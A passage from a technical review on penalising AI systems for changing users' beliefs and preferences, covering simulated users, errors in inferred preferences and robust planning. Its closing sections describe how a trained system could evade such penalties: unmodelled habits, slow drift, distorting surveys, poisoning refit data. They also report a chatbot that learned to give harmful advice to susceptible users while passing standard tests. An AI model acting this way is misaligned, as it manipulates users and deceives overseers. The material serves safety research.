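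*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three language models to simulate participants in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing attitudes to climate change, which had 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all converted to 100-point scales. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points of two standard regression models. But the language models' errors in the treatment effects were about 9 points, twice those of the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the treatment effects was only 0.10.

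Li and Ji compared how realistic the answers from different prompts were using only the control group, as a designer would have to do before running an experiment. A prompt that included examples from similar respondents gave the most realistic answers, but it increased the errors in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that asked the model to reason from a psychological theory reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations, but a designer choosing by realism would not reliably have selected it.

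The models also overstated the link between beliefs and behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 in answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A designer who used such a simulator to predict behaviour would expect people to act on a new belief more often than they do. All three models were small and dated from 2024 or 2025, so current models may make smaller errors, but for any model, giving realistic answers is different from predicting effects accurately.

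### Checking for remembered results

A language model could also predict an experiment correctly because its training data included the result. Such recall wouldn't help predict the effects of a new chatbot, which nobody has measured. The simplest check is to test the model on experiments published after its training data ended. In the 2026 version of the work by Hewitt and colleagues, correlations remained high for these experiments, so memory can't explain most of the success.

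Another way to check whether a model relies on memory is to change the information in the prompt. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* swapped the names of countries and reversed some of the data supplied about them. A model that relied on memory would follow the names and ignore the data. Reversing the figures on people's own willingness to act made all four models less accurate, so they were all using the data to some extent. The average error rose from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points for GPT but only from 5.4 to 6.2 for Claude, which may have been relying more on memory.

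The same idea works for persuasive messages. When Li and Ji rewrote a message about the scientific consensus on climate change to argue the opposite, the effect on belief that GPT-4o-mini predicted fell by about 4.5 points, as it should if the model responds to the content. The predicted effects on behaviour made less sense. Removing the message's persuasive force raised the predicted effect by 3.5 points, and reversing its argument lowered the effect by 1.3 points.

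### One person's change

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares individuals with their simulated counterparts. The researchers asked 391 people in Britain about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again, which gave 1,173 pairs of ratings. Six language models then predicted each second rating from the same comments and the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic traits and personality scores.

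The table shows two measures of error. The mean difference is the average of the person's rating minus the simulated rating. The mean absolute error is the average size of these differences, regardless of direction.

| Model | Mean difference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.055 | 0.74 |
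| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.011 | 0.82 |

GPT-5 Mini has the mean difference closest to zero but the second-largest absolute error. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean difference but not in the absolute error. For example, if a simulator rates 41 out of 100 people one step too high, 41 one step too low and 18 correctly, its mean difference is zero and it predicts the group's average exactly, but its mean absolute error is 0.82 because it is wrong about 82 people.

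Only Llama showed a statistically significant bias in one direction. GPT-5.2 would have too (p = 0.017) if Pohl and colleagues had not used a stricter threshold to account for testing six models. Such a correction is normal practice, but here it means a model can more easily count as unbiased. They also found differences for particular topics and sets of comments that cancelled out in the overall average.

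All of these results depend on giving the model the person's real first rating. When the models had to predict that rating from the other information, all six produced the wrong distribution, with too few strong opinions, and their predictions of the second rating were then significantly biased. Demographic traits and personality scores made no consistent difference to accuracy, and they hardly predicted how the real participants changed. A designer therefore can't use descriptions of users in place of a survey of their current opinions.

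### Too many small changes

The models also got the spread of changes wrong. People usually kept their first rating, but those who changed it often changed it by a lot. The models changed their ratings more often but by smaller amounts.

A simulator that misses large belief changes would distort a penalty that squares each change, even if it predicts the average size of the change correctly. Suppose 20 out of 100 people move by two steps, while the simulator has 40 people move by one step. The average size of the change is 0.40 in both cases, but the average squared change is 0.80 for the real people and 0.40 for the simulated ones, so the simulator would halve the penalty.

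*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that simulated people change their minds too readily. It built digital twins of 341 people who had given their opinions, seen other people's and had a chance to revise their own. The twins moved towards other people's opinions more easily than the real participants did. Pohl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this may be because chatbots tend to do something whenever a prompt mentions it as an option, and these prompts mention changing one's mind.

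Everyone in the study by Pohl and colleagues read comments, so it doesn't show how many ratings would have changed anyway. Some of the models' apparent error must be noise in people's answers, which no simulator could predict. The comments were also public, so the models may have seen them and people's reactions to them in training, which would make the models look better than they are. Reading three comments and answering on a five-step scale is also very different from talking with a chatbot for months.

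### Which arguments change minds

A simulator has to distinguish persuasive messages from unpersuasive ones to calculate different penalties for them. Pohl and colleagues asked participants and models to rank the three comments by how convincing they were, then compared the rankings using a measure that is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The six models' averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, so their rankings were essentially unrelated to those of the people they were simulating.

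*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) studied this with far more arguments, taken from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. It used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

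The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.59 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.18. The worst, GPT-4o mini, was right 54% of the time and scored 0.08.

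The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted most replies, including 84% of those that had persuaded the poster and 75% of those that had not. GLM-4.7 rejected most replies, accepting 38% and 27% respectively. The results also depended on the prompt. Gemini accepted 80% of all replies when asked to play the poster, but 20% of the same replies when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

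Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies that brought in new content were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to the models, and assertive language helped persuade only people. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of people and 24% of simulated people, although this comparison rests on only about 60 replies. The models also overestimated how persuasive some appeals to the writer's credentials or experience were. Replies that combined such an appeal with logic and emotion persuaded 57% of people and 66% of simulated people. A penalty based on these models would probably be too lenient on emotional manipulation and too strict on appeals to expertise.

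Chen and colleagues also say that models favour formatting such as bullet points. The estimated effect was slightly larger for people but statistically significant only for the models.

The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so they share many errors that averaging several models would not remove.

This study also has several limits. The forum attracts people who want their views challenged. Its yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete reversal, and a reply counts as a failure if it persuaded the poster only after further discussion. The models had no information about the posters except what the posters had written. Other people might also find these verdicts hard to predict, so a low kappa doesn't show that models are worse at predicting them than people are.

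### How small errors compound

After the first round of a long simulation, each prediction starts from the previously predicted belief. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "simulation drift". Their models did reasonably well on average when they started from people's real opinions, but badly when they started from their own predictions.

Suppose someone's opinion stays at 2 on the five-step scale, while a simulator moves it 5% of the way towards neutral in each round. After one round the error is 0.10, which would be hard to detect in a survey. After ten rounds the simulated opinion is 1.20, and after fifty it is 0.15.

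Small errors that always go in the same direction eventually add up to more than larger random ones. If each round adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds and reaches 1.0 after 100 rounds. A constant error of 0.02 per round adds up to 0.5 after 25 rounds, which equals the standard deviation of the random total, and to 2.0 after 100 rounds, which is twice as large. A test of a single round could easily miss the constant error.

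Subtracting the baseline removes only the errors that both simulated futures share. If the simulator pulls both towards neutral by 5% per round, it shrinks the gap between them. If the system caused a lasting change of 0.50, the change would appear as 0.30 after ten rounds and 0.04 after fifty, and the designer would conclude that the system's influence had worn off.

Pohl and colleagues inferred the risk of drift from single rounds and did not run a longer simulation. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated ten rounds of social media posts among users. When two persuaders argued for opposite sides, the users' average opinions ended up close to the opinion the language model gave when it wasn't playing a role. The simulated users seem to have been drawn toward the model's own opinion, even though they were supposed to have different ones. The study did not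 include a comparison with real people, who might also have settled near some common opinion but would have had no reason to settle near the model's.

### Predictions weeks ahead

No published study seems to have compared simulated people with real people weeks after a persuasive conversation. Pohl and colleagues measured opinions within a single session, and Moore and colleagues compared their Bayesian-network simulator with the beliefs of 76 people just before and after a conversation.

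The closest thing to a longer test is *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which used 16 rounds of surveys that followed Americans from April 2020 to January 2021. But in each round, the researchers gave the digital twins each person's latest answers to some questions and had the twins predict the answers to others. This tests whether a twin can fill in gaps in someone's present opinions. To test whether twins can forecast change, researchers would have to have them predict the later rounds from the first one alone.

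Researchers could run such a test with existing conversations from the 2026 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders. They could ask simulators to predict each participant's opinion at the follow-up, a median of ten months later, and check whether the simulated effect fades as much as the real one did. The simulators' training data would have to end before the results came out.

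### Uses in a penalty

The evidence best supports using simulated people to compare the average short-term effects of messages on attitudes, especially when the messages are very different. A designer could use these comparisons to discard the most manipulative versions of a system early and decide which of the others to test on real people. Those tests would also show how much to scale down the predicted effects. The simulations should start from opinions that real users have recently reported and be short enough to limit drift.

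The evidence doesn't support penalising a system for the predicted change in one user. Even when given the user's real starting opinion, the models were off by 0.64 to 0.90 steps on a five-step scale, and most conversations probably change people by less than that. Averaging over many users would remove the random part of these errors, so the predictions may be good enough for a penalty on the average change. Averaging wouldn't make them good enough for a penalty on squared changes or on the share of users who change a lot, because the simulators produce too few large changes. For lasting effects, multiplying the predicted immediate effect by the measured fraction that persists in real people would be better than simulating the months that follow.

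## How model errors produce wrong penalties

An error in a penalty matters only if it leads the designer to pick the wrong policy. Suppose a recommender brings users' interest in political news to 0.50 instead of 0.30, an induced change of 0.20. If it is worth 0.10 more to users than the comparison policy, and λ = 1, it scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The comparison policy scores zero, so the designer should reject the recommender.

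Now suppose the model gets the end state right but predicts a baseline of 0.45. The estimated change is only 0.05 and the estimated score is +0.05, so the designer launches the recommender. The model counts most of the recommender's influence as change that would have happened anyway. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the learned model also underestimated the influence of the most manipulative recommenders.

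The opposite error blocks a harmless policy. If the true baseline is 0.45 and the model predicts 0.30, the true score is +0.05 and the estimated score is −0.10. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can also block safe policies because no list of acceptable ways for people to change is likely to be complete.

In the first example, the decision flips once the predicted baseline passes 0.40, an error of 0.10. In general, the decision stays correct as long as the error in the induced change is smaller than the size of the true score divided by λ. Policies with true scores near zero are therefore easy to misjudge, but misjudging them does little harm. For example, if λ = 1 and the error is at most 0.15, any policy that the designer wrongly accepts has a true score of at least −0.15.

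### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

As with simulated users, an error cancels if it shifts both futures by the same amount. Suppose the designer switches the recommender off and users' preferences drift back to a set point, as in hedonic adaptation. The gap between the two futures shrinks by the same share each month wherever the set point is, so an error in the set point cancels exactly. But an error in the decay rate changes the predicted gap, and therefore the penalty. The next table assumes that 90% of the gap actually remains from one month to the next, while the model assumes 70%, and that the penalty applies to the gap that remains at a chosen time.

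| Months after switching off | True gap | Predicted gap | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.10 |

The wrong decay rate changes the decision at three and five months but not at one or twelve. Under both the true and the wrong rate, little of the gap has faded after one month and most of it has gone after twelve. If the penalty instead adds up the gap over all months, the error grows with the time horizon, and the model eventually underestimates the total by a factor of three.

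An error in the starting state cancels under some comparison policies but not others. Under the mere-exposure rule with γ = 0.1, every item, whatever it is, shrinks the error by a tenth. If the comparison is with random recommendations, users see ten items in both futures, so the error cancels. If the comparison is with no system, a starting error of 0.10 shrinks to 0.035 in the future with the system but stays at 0.10 in the future without it, so the induced change is off by 0.065.

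An error in the choice model can rescale the preferences inferred in both futures. If users choose with β = 5 and the designer assumes β = 10, the inferred preferences are half as strong, 0.25 and 0.15 instead of 0.50 and 0.30. The estimated change falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the score rises to zero. This rescaling would not affect a ranking of policies by induced change alone, but it does affect how the change compares with a benefit measured in other units.

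Small errors at each step also matter more over a long horizon. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* limits how much a designer can lose, in the worst case, by choosing the best policy for a slightly wrong model. The 2026 paper's limit is

2 × min(1, √2 × γ/(1 − γ) × √ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count, and ε is the largest error the designer allows for, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. With ε = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.25 when γ = 0.9, a horizon of roughly ten steps. When γ = 0.99, a horizon of roughly a hundred steps, the formula reaches its ceiling of 2 and provides no guarantee.

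### How wrong an inferred preference can be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in a choice model can, in the worst case, distort the inferred preferences by an amount limited only by the range of possible preferences. For any record of actions from a continuous range, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the preference inferred for this person is still more than half the largest possible value. When the range of possible preferences is unlimited, the error can be arbitrarily large.

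Their example is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A preference θ near 0 means the person likes low numbers, and a θ near 1 means they like high ones. This person's θ is close to 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny range of numbers around 1. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the system infers a θ of about 1.

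For this to happen, the person's quirk has to coincide with the recorded choice, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Under more favourable assumptions, they prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's, over the situations the person encounters. c measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as θ varies. If c = 2 and D = 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 0.10. The limit on the squared error is proportional to D, so halving the limit on the error requires dividing D by four.

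The main assumption, strong log-concavity, implies that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as θ rises. The assumption can fail in ordinary cases. For example, people with no interest in a subject skip an introductory article about it, and so do experts, while people in between read it. The proof also assumes that the data point to a single best answer.

Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result in simple navigation tasks and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They simulated players with biases such as short-sightedness or false beliefs about the game's physics, and also trained a program to imitate ten real players. As the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred preference shrank, with no sign of sudden large errors. This is encouraging, but the preference was a single number that the researchers already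 knew, such as the position of the landing pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to both assumptions and to the measure of error. Two sets of preferences can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on rankings, they prove that a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions can make the inferred preferences almost unrelated to the true ones.

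Suppose a person gains 900 on entering some state and loses 1,000 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. At 0.91, the loss is worth 910, and the remaining 10 can outweigh ordinary rewards of around 1. A system that assumes the wrong discount factor can't rule out such preferences from behaviour alone. These preferences would be strange, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible preferences might avoid the problem. A wrong β does no harm by their measure, because it only rescales preferences, but it can distort a penalty that compares those preferences with a benefit on a different scale.

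Only part of the optimistic result carries over to transition models. Designers often fit these models by maximum likelihood too, so a similar limit should apply to their parameters under similar assumptions. But D covers only the situations in the data, and the penalty requires a forecast under a policy that may lead to different situations. For example, D could not distinguish models A and B from the discussion of identifiability, although they gave different predictions of the change that would remain once the exposure stopped. Improving the fit to existing logs therefore doesn't guarantee a better penalty.

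### Wrong assumptions about options and motives

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

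The researchers simulated five kinds of mistake about the options, with 24 runs for each. Regret is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options, so negative regret means the mistake increased the robot's reward.

| Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | 0.00 |
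| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for all five, so most mistakes did no damage. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In such cases the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone who dislikes horror is shown only two horror films and picks the milder one. If the log omits the other horror film and lists two comedies that were never shown, a model will infer that this person prefers horror to comedy.

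Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. That seems questionable for recommenders, because their logs often list items that the user never scrolled to. Counting those items as options would repeat the mistake in the peanut example. Recording what was visible on the screen would be better. The error also may not cancel when the two futures are compared. If a new layout moves political stories to the top, users will notice and click on more of them, and a model that assumes people always look at the whole slate will infer a growing interest in politics only under the new layout.

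Inferring preferences with the wrong model of decision-making can be worse than ignoring behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, then inferred their preferences with a model that assumed rational choice plus noise. The inferred preferences were often less accurate than the initial guess made before observing any behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. Under the model, this behaviour implies that the two rewards are worth about the same to them.

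Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. This is useful for designers, who may know that people scroll impulsively but not how impulsive each person is. However, all of this evidence comes from simulations of people with one bias at a time.

### Planning for the worst model

A cautious designer can calculate the penalty under every model that fits the data and use the largest penalty. The end state and baseline in each calculation have to come from the same model. Suppose one model predicts an end state of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.30, and another predicts 0.60 and 0.45. The induced changes are 0.20 and 0.15, so the largest penalty uses 0.20. Subtracting the first model's baseline from the second model's end state would give 0.30, a change that neither model predicts.

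*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the worst value of a parameter may differ from one state to another, even though the parameter can have only one value. If a user's rate of change is fixed, picking the worst rate separately at each step will exaggerate the danger. Keeping the rate the same throughout can make the calculation much harder. Finding the worst case is then NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem, so designers may have to check a limited number of models instead.

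Anyone using these models also has to decide how wrong they could be. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) allows for hidden influences that multiply or divide the odds of each transition by up to a factor of Δ. Suppose the estimated probability that a user becomes interested in a topic is 0.30. The paper's constraint then allows any probability from 0.18 to 0.46 if Δ = 2, and from 0.04 to 0.81 if Δ = 10. A large Δ allows almost any induced change, and it may not be possible to determine the right Δ from the log alone.

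Worst-case planning does protect against bad models in experiments. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compared it with planning for a single assumed causal model, using 100 recorded paths in each test. The paper reported consistently better worst-case results, although that is what the method optimises. In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), replacing the worst model with a randomly chosen one made performance worse and more variable. The researchers attribute this to policies that came to rely on the more favourable models.

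### What caution costs

The recommender in the earlier example takes users to 0.50, and a gentler one takes them to 0.32. Both have a benefit of 0.10, and the true baseline is 0.30. Three hypothetical models fit the data and agree on these end states, but predict baselines of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45.

| Recommender | True score | Score if the baseline is 0.45 | Average of the three scores | Lowest of the three scores |
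|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes users to 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Takes users to 0.32 | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

A designer who trusts the model with a baseline of 0.45 approves the harmful recommender and blocks the gentle one, and both decisions are wrong. Averaging the three models' scores gets both decisions right, but only because the other two models outweigh the bad one. Using the lowest of the three scores blocks the harmful recommender but also blocks the gentle one, which would have been worth 0.08. No recommender with a benefit of 0.10 can have a lowest score above zero under these three models, because wherever users end up, at least one predicted baseline is 0.10 or more away, and the penalty for that distance cancels the benefit.

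Suppose nine out of ten proposed recommenders are like the gentle one. Accepting all ten would give a total true score of 9 × 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.62, while worst-case planning would accept none and score zero. Worst-case planning makes more sense when the possible harm is much larger than the benefits, or when training steers the system towards policies whose effects the model underestimates.

Inaction passes every such test if it is the baseline. Kanwal and Tran make a similar criticism of a rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. They expect this rule to recommend inaction often.

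Better evidence helps a cautious designer avoid rejecting acceptable recommenders. If an experiment rules out the baseline of 0.45, the gentle recommender's lowest score rises to +0.03, while the harmful one's stays at −0.15. The designer can then accept the gentle recommender and reject the harmful one without taking more risk.

### Ensembles and intervals

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data, usually from different random starting points. Designers treat disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty. *ROLeR* (2024) describes a recommender that takes the largest variance predicted by any model in the ensemble and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. This penalises uncertainty about how users will respond to an item, but a designer could penalise uncertainty about induced change in the same way.

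Agreement within an ensemble can be misleading. If five networks share a wrong choice model, they might predict baselines between 0.43 and 0.47 when the true baseline is 0.30. *ROLeR* and *DARLR* (2025) point out that the uncertainty estimate depends on the quality of the underlying models. An ensemble would be more informative if its members made different assumptions, such as mere exposure in one and hedonic adaptation in another.

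Statistical intervals have the same weakness. Suppose the model wrongly estimates an induced change of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, and the designer penalises the upper end of a 90% interval, about 0.13. The harmful recommender then scores −0.03, and the designer correctly rejects it. Four times as much data of the same kind would halve the standard error without correcting the estimate. The upper end would fall to 0.09, and the recommender would pass.

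Penalising uncertainty can also change what users see. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) warns that this penalty favours items the system has recommended often, because the models have more data on them, and neglects rarely recommended ones. A penalty meant to prevent unwanted influence could therefore narrow the range of items users see, which may itself change their tastes.

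### Checks before and after launch

Testing a model on new users of an old policy is a weak check, because the penalty depends on forecasts for other policies. A stronger check is to leave out all the data from one policy, fit the model to the rest, and predict the missing results. Leaving out the most unusual policy gives the best idea of how far the model can extrapolate. The baseline needs a separate test, such as a survey of people under the comparison policy. If preferences vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.20, the average from a survey of 100 people has a standard error of 0.02, which is easily precise enough to show that a predicted baseline of 0.45 is wrong if the true value is 0.30.

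After launch, a designer can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the comparison policy. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so a true change of 0.20 would be easy to distinguish from the predicted 0.05. Detecting smaller errors takes more people, about 800 per group for a standard error of 0.01. The comparison should use survey answers, not clicks.

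Members of a comparison group miss out on any benefit the system brings, and the system may still influence them through friends who use it. The comparison also can't reveal harm until some people have already changed. Launching to a few hundred users first limits how many people are harmed, though it won't show effects that take years to develop.

The designer can then refit the model to the new results, and policies that adapt in this way can do much better than fixed ones. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two actions and two possible models, and each action succeeds under only one model. The best fixed policy picks at random every time and succeeds half the time. An adaptive policy picks at random once, sees which action works and uses it from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, adapting raises the guaranteed reward from about 2.4 to 4.3. But the example returns to its starting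 point after each attempt, whereas a user whose preferences have changed may not change back.

Refitting can also change a part of the model that was already right. If the observed baseline is 0.30 instead of the predicted 0.45, the model may have the wrong starting state, drift or set point. Researchers need to survey the comparison group repeatedly to tell which.

More data won't help if no setting of the model's parameters can match how people behave, or if the feedback is biased. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses these two problems together to explain why chatbots flatter their users. Human raters often prefer agreement to accuracy, and a system with too simple a model of their preferences learns that they want agreement. Refitting the model on more of the same ratings would reinforce this mistake.

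## How an AI system can exploit the model of the person

Training makes errors in a model of the person more serious, because it tries many policies and keeps those that score well. Some policies score well because they influence people less, and others because the model underestimates their influence.

Suppose every available policy changes users by 0.20 and brings a benefit of 0.10, so each has a true score of −0.10 when λ = 1. The model's predictions of induced change are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows the average result when training picks the policy with the lowest predicted change.

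| Policies tried | Lowest predicted change | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.07 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | +0.06 | −0.10 |

With 100 policies to choose from, the designer would usually launch one they should reject. Testing the model on randomly chosen policies wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions for those are right on average. Real training also adjusts a policy step by step towards a higher score, so it can lead to much larger errors than a random search would. This can happen even if the AI system doesn't understand people or intend to deceive them.

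### Ways around a penalty

A penalty can't cover a change in something the model leaves out. For example, a video app's model might track each user's interest in various topics but not their habit of opening the app when bored. Frequent notifications strengthen the habit, which raises engagement just as a change in tastes would. Because the penalty discourages changing users' tastes but not strengthening the habit, training with the penalty may strengthen the habit more than training without it.

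Slow changes can escape a penalty if the model doesn't predict far enough ahead. Suppose the app persuades someone to follow several political accounts. Their interest in politics would otherwise have stayed at 0.20, but it moves 2% of the remaining distance towards 1 each week, reaching 0.26 after four weeks and 0.72 after a year. A model with a four-week horizon predicts a change of only 0.06. The penalty would be larger if the app instead raised their interest to 0.30 for a month and then let it fall back, although that has far less effect in the long run.

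A system can also affect the measurement. A chatbot might raise a user's confidence in a claim from 0.50 to 0.70, then remind them just before the monthly survey that they have always called themselves undecided. If they answer 0.50 again, the measured change is zero, and training reinforces the reminder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when preferences are hidden, a designer could compare the actions people would take in a fixed situation, such as choosing from the same 20 headlines every month. This measure is harder to distort by talking to people, but a system could leave those choices unchanged while changing what people choose everywhere else.

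A system can also exploit the refitting of the model, because it helps produce the new data. In the earlier example, a recommender raised users' interest in political news to 0.50, when it would otherwise have reached 0.30. Suppose it did this with comedy sketches that the log doesn't label as political. In the log, interest then appears to rise in people who saw hardly any politics, so the refitted model might put the baseline at 0.45. The predicted induced change for the same policy would then fall from 0.20 to 0.05. The designer could detect the error by assigning a random group of users to the comparison policy and estimating the baseline from them instead of from the log.

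A wrong baseline can also reward a system for keeping people as they are. If the model predicts that a user's interest in politics will stay at 0.20, but an election would have raised it to 0.30, a system that hides the election news is not penalized for the change of −0.10 it induces. The user's interest stays at 0.20, as the model predicted, so the forecast looks accurate when the designer checks it.

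No published experiment seems to have trained a system with a penalty on preference change and then looked for these routes. The closest is the 2022 recommender experiment by Carroll and colleagues, where training on the learned model gave a slightly better estimated score but a slightly worse true score than training on the simulated users. There is much more evidence about agents trained with simulated users for other purposes. The experiments in the next two subsections did not penalise preference change, but they show how training can exploit an unrealistic model of a person.

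### Agents that adapted to one simulated user

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on service tasks such as booking a business trip within company rules, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward depended on how close the company's database came to the correct final state, so an agent couldn't earn it just by sounding convincing.

In one test, researchers trained the same model twice and varied only the simulated customer's temperature, which sets how randomly a language model chooses words. The agent trained with the predictable customer (temperature 0.1) earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than the agent trained with the varied customer (temperature 1.0).

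The researchers then had a different language model, GPT-4.1, play the customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The same agent's scores stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, so a designer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the decline. With GPT-4.1, the agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually scored higher than the other agent.

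Zeng and colleagues think that the agent trained with the predictable customer learned phrasings that reliably drew hints or favourable replies from that customer. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the agent had too little practice with unexpected replies. The test also shows only that the agent did worse with one unfamiliar simulator, not that it would do worse with real customers.

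In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and had 283 participants compare the results. Training with a language model told to play a user raised the assistant's reward, but people preferred the trained version to the original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator was a model fine-tuned on messages from real users, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. Training with the role-playing model therefore raised the reward without making the assistant noticeably better or worse for people.

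Language models that role-play users are poor substitutes for real people, partly because they are too easy to deal with. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users but 82 to 84% when leading chat models played the user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often go along with an assistant's mistakes, and that an assistant can learn in training to exploit this and win approval without doing the task. When a simulated user is used to calculate a penalty for influence, the more dangerous flaw is a failure to react to messages that would change a real person, because those messages escape the penalty and training will favour them.

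Phan and colleagues also tested whether agents trained with one simulator work with others. They built a simulator from human conversations and people's own reports of what they were thinking, and trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as keeping criteria secret or gradually changing the request. They trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and tested both with nine other simulated users in eight environments. The first agent scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. When they also turned the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes during training, the average rose to 31.09.

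These results show that the choice of simulator affects what carries over to unfamiliar users, but not that the agent trained with GPT-5.5 was exploiting that simulator. That agent may just have learned less. All nine test users were also language models.

### Behaviour aimed at susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot can learn through training to single out the users who are easiest to exploit. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. In a therapy setting, for example, a user tempted by drugs would approve of a chatbot that encouraged drug use.

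The chatbot learned to do so even when only 2% of users were gameable. It identified them from background information about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests would not have caught the problem.

A penalty on average change could miss this kind of targeting too, since even a large change in 2% of users barely affects the average. (The experiment measured harmful advice, not how much anyone changed.)

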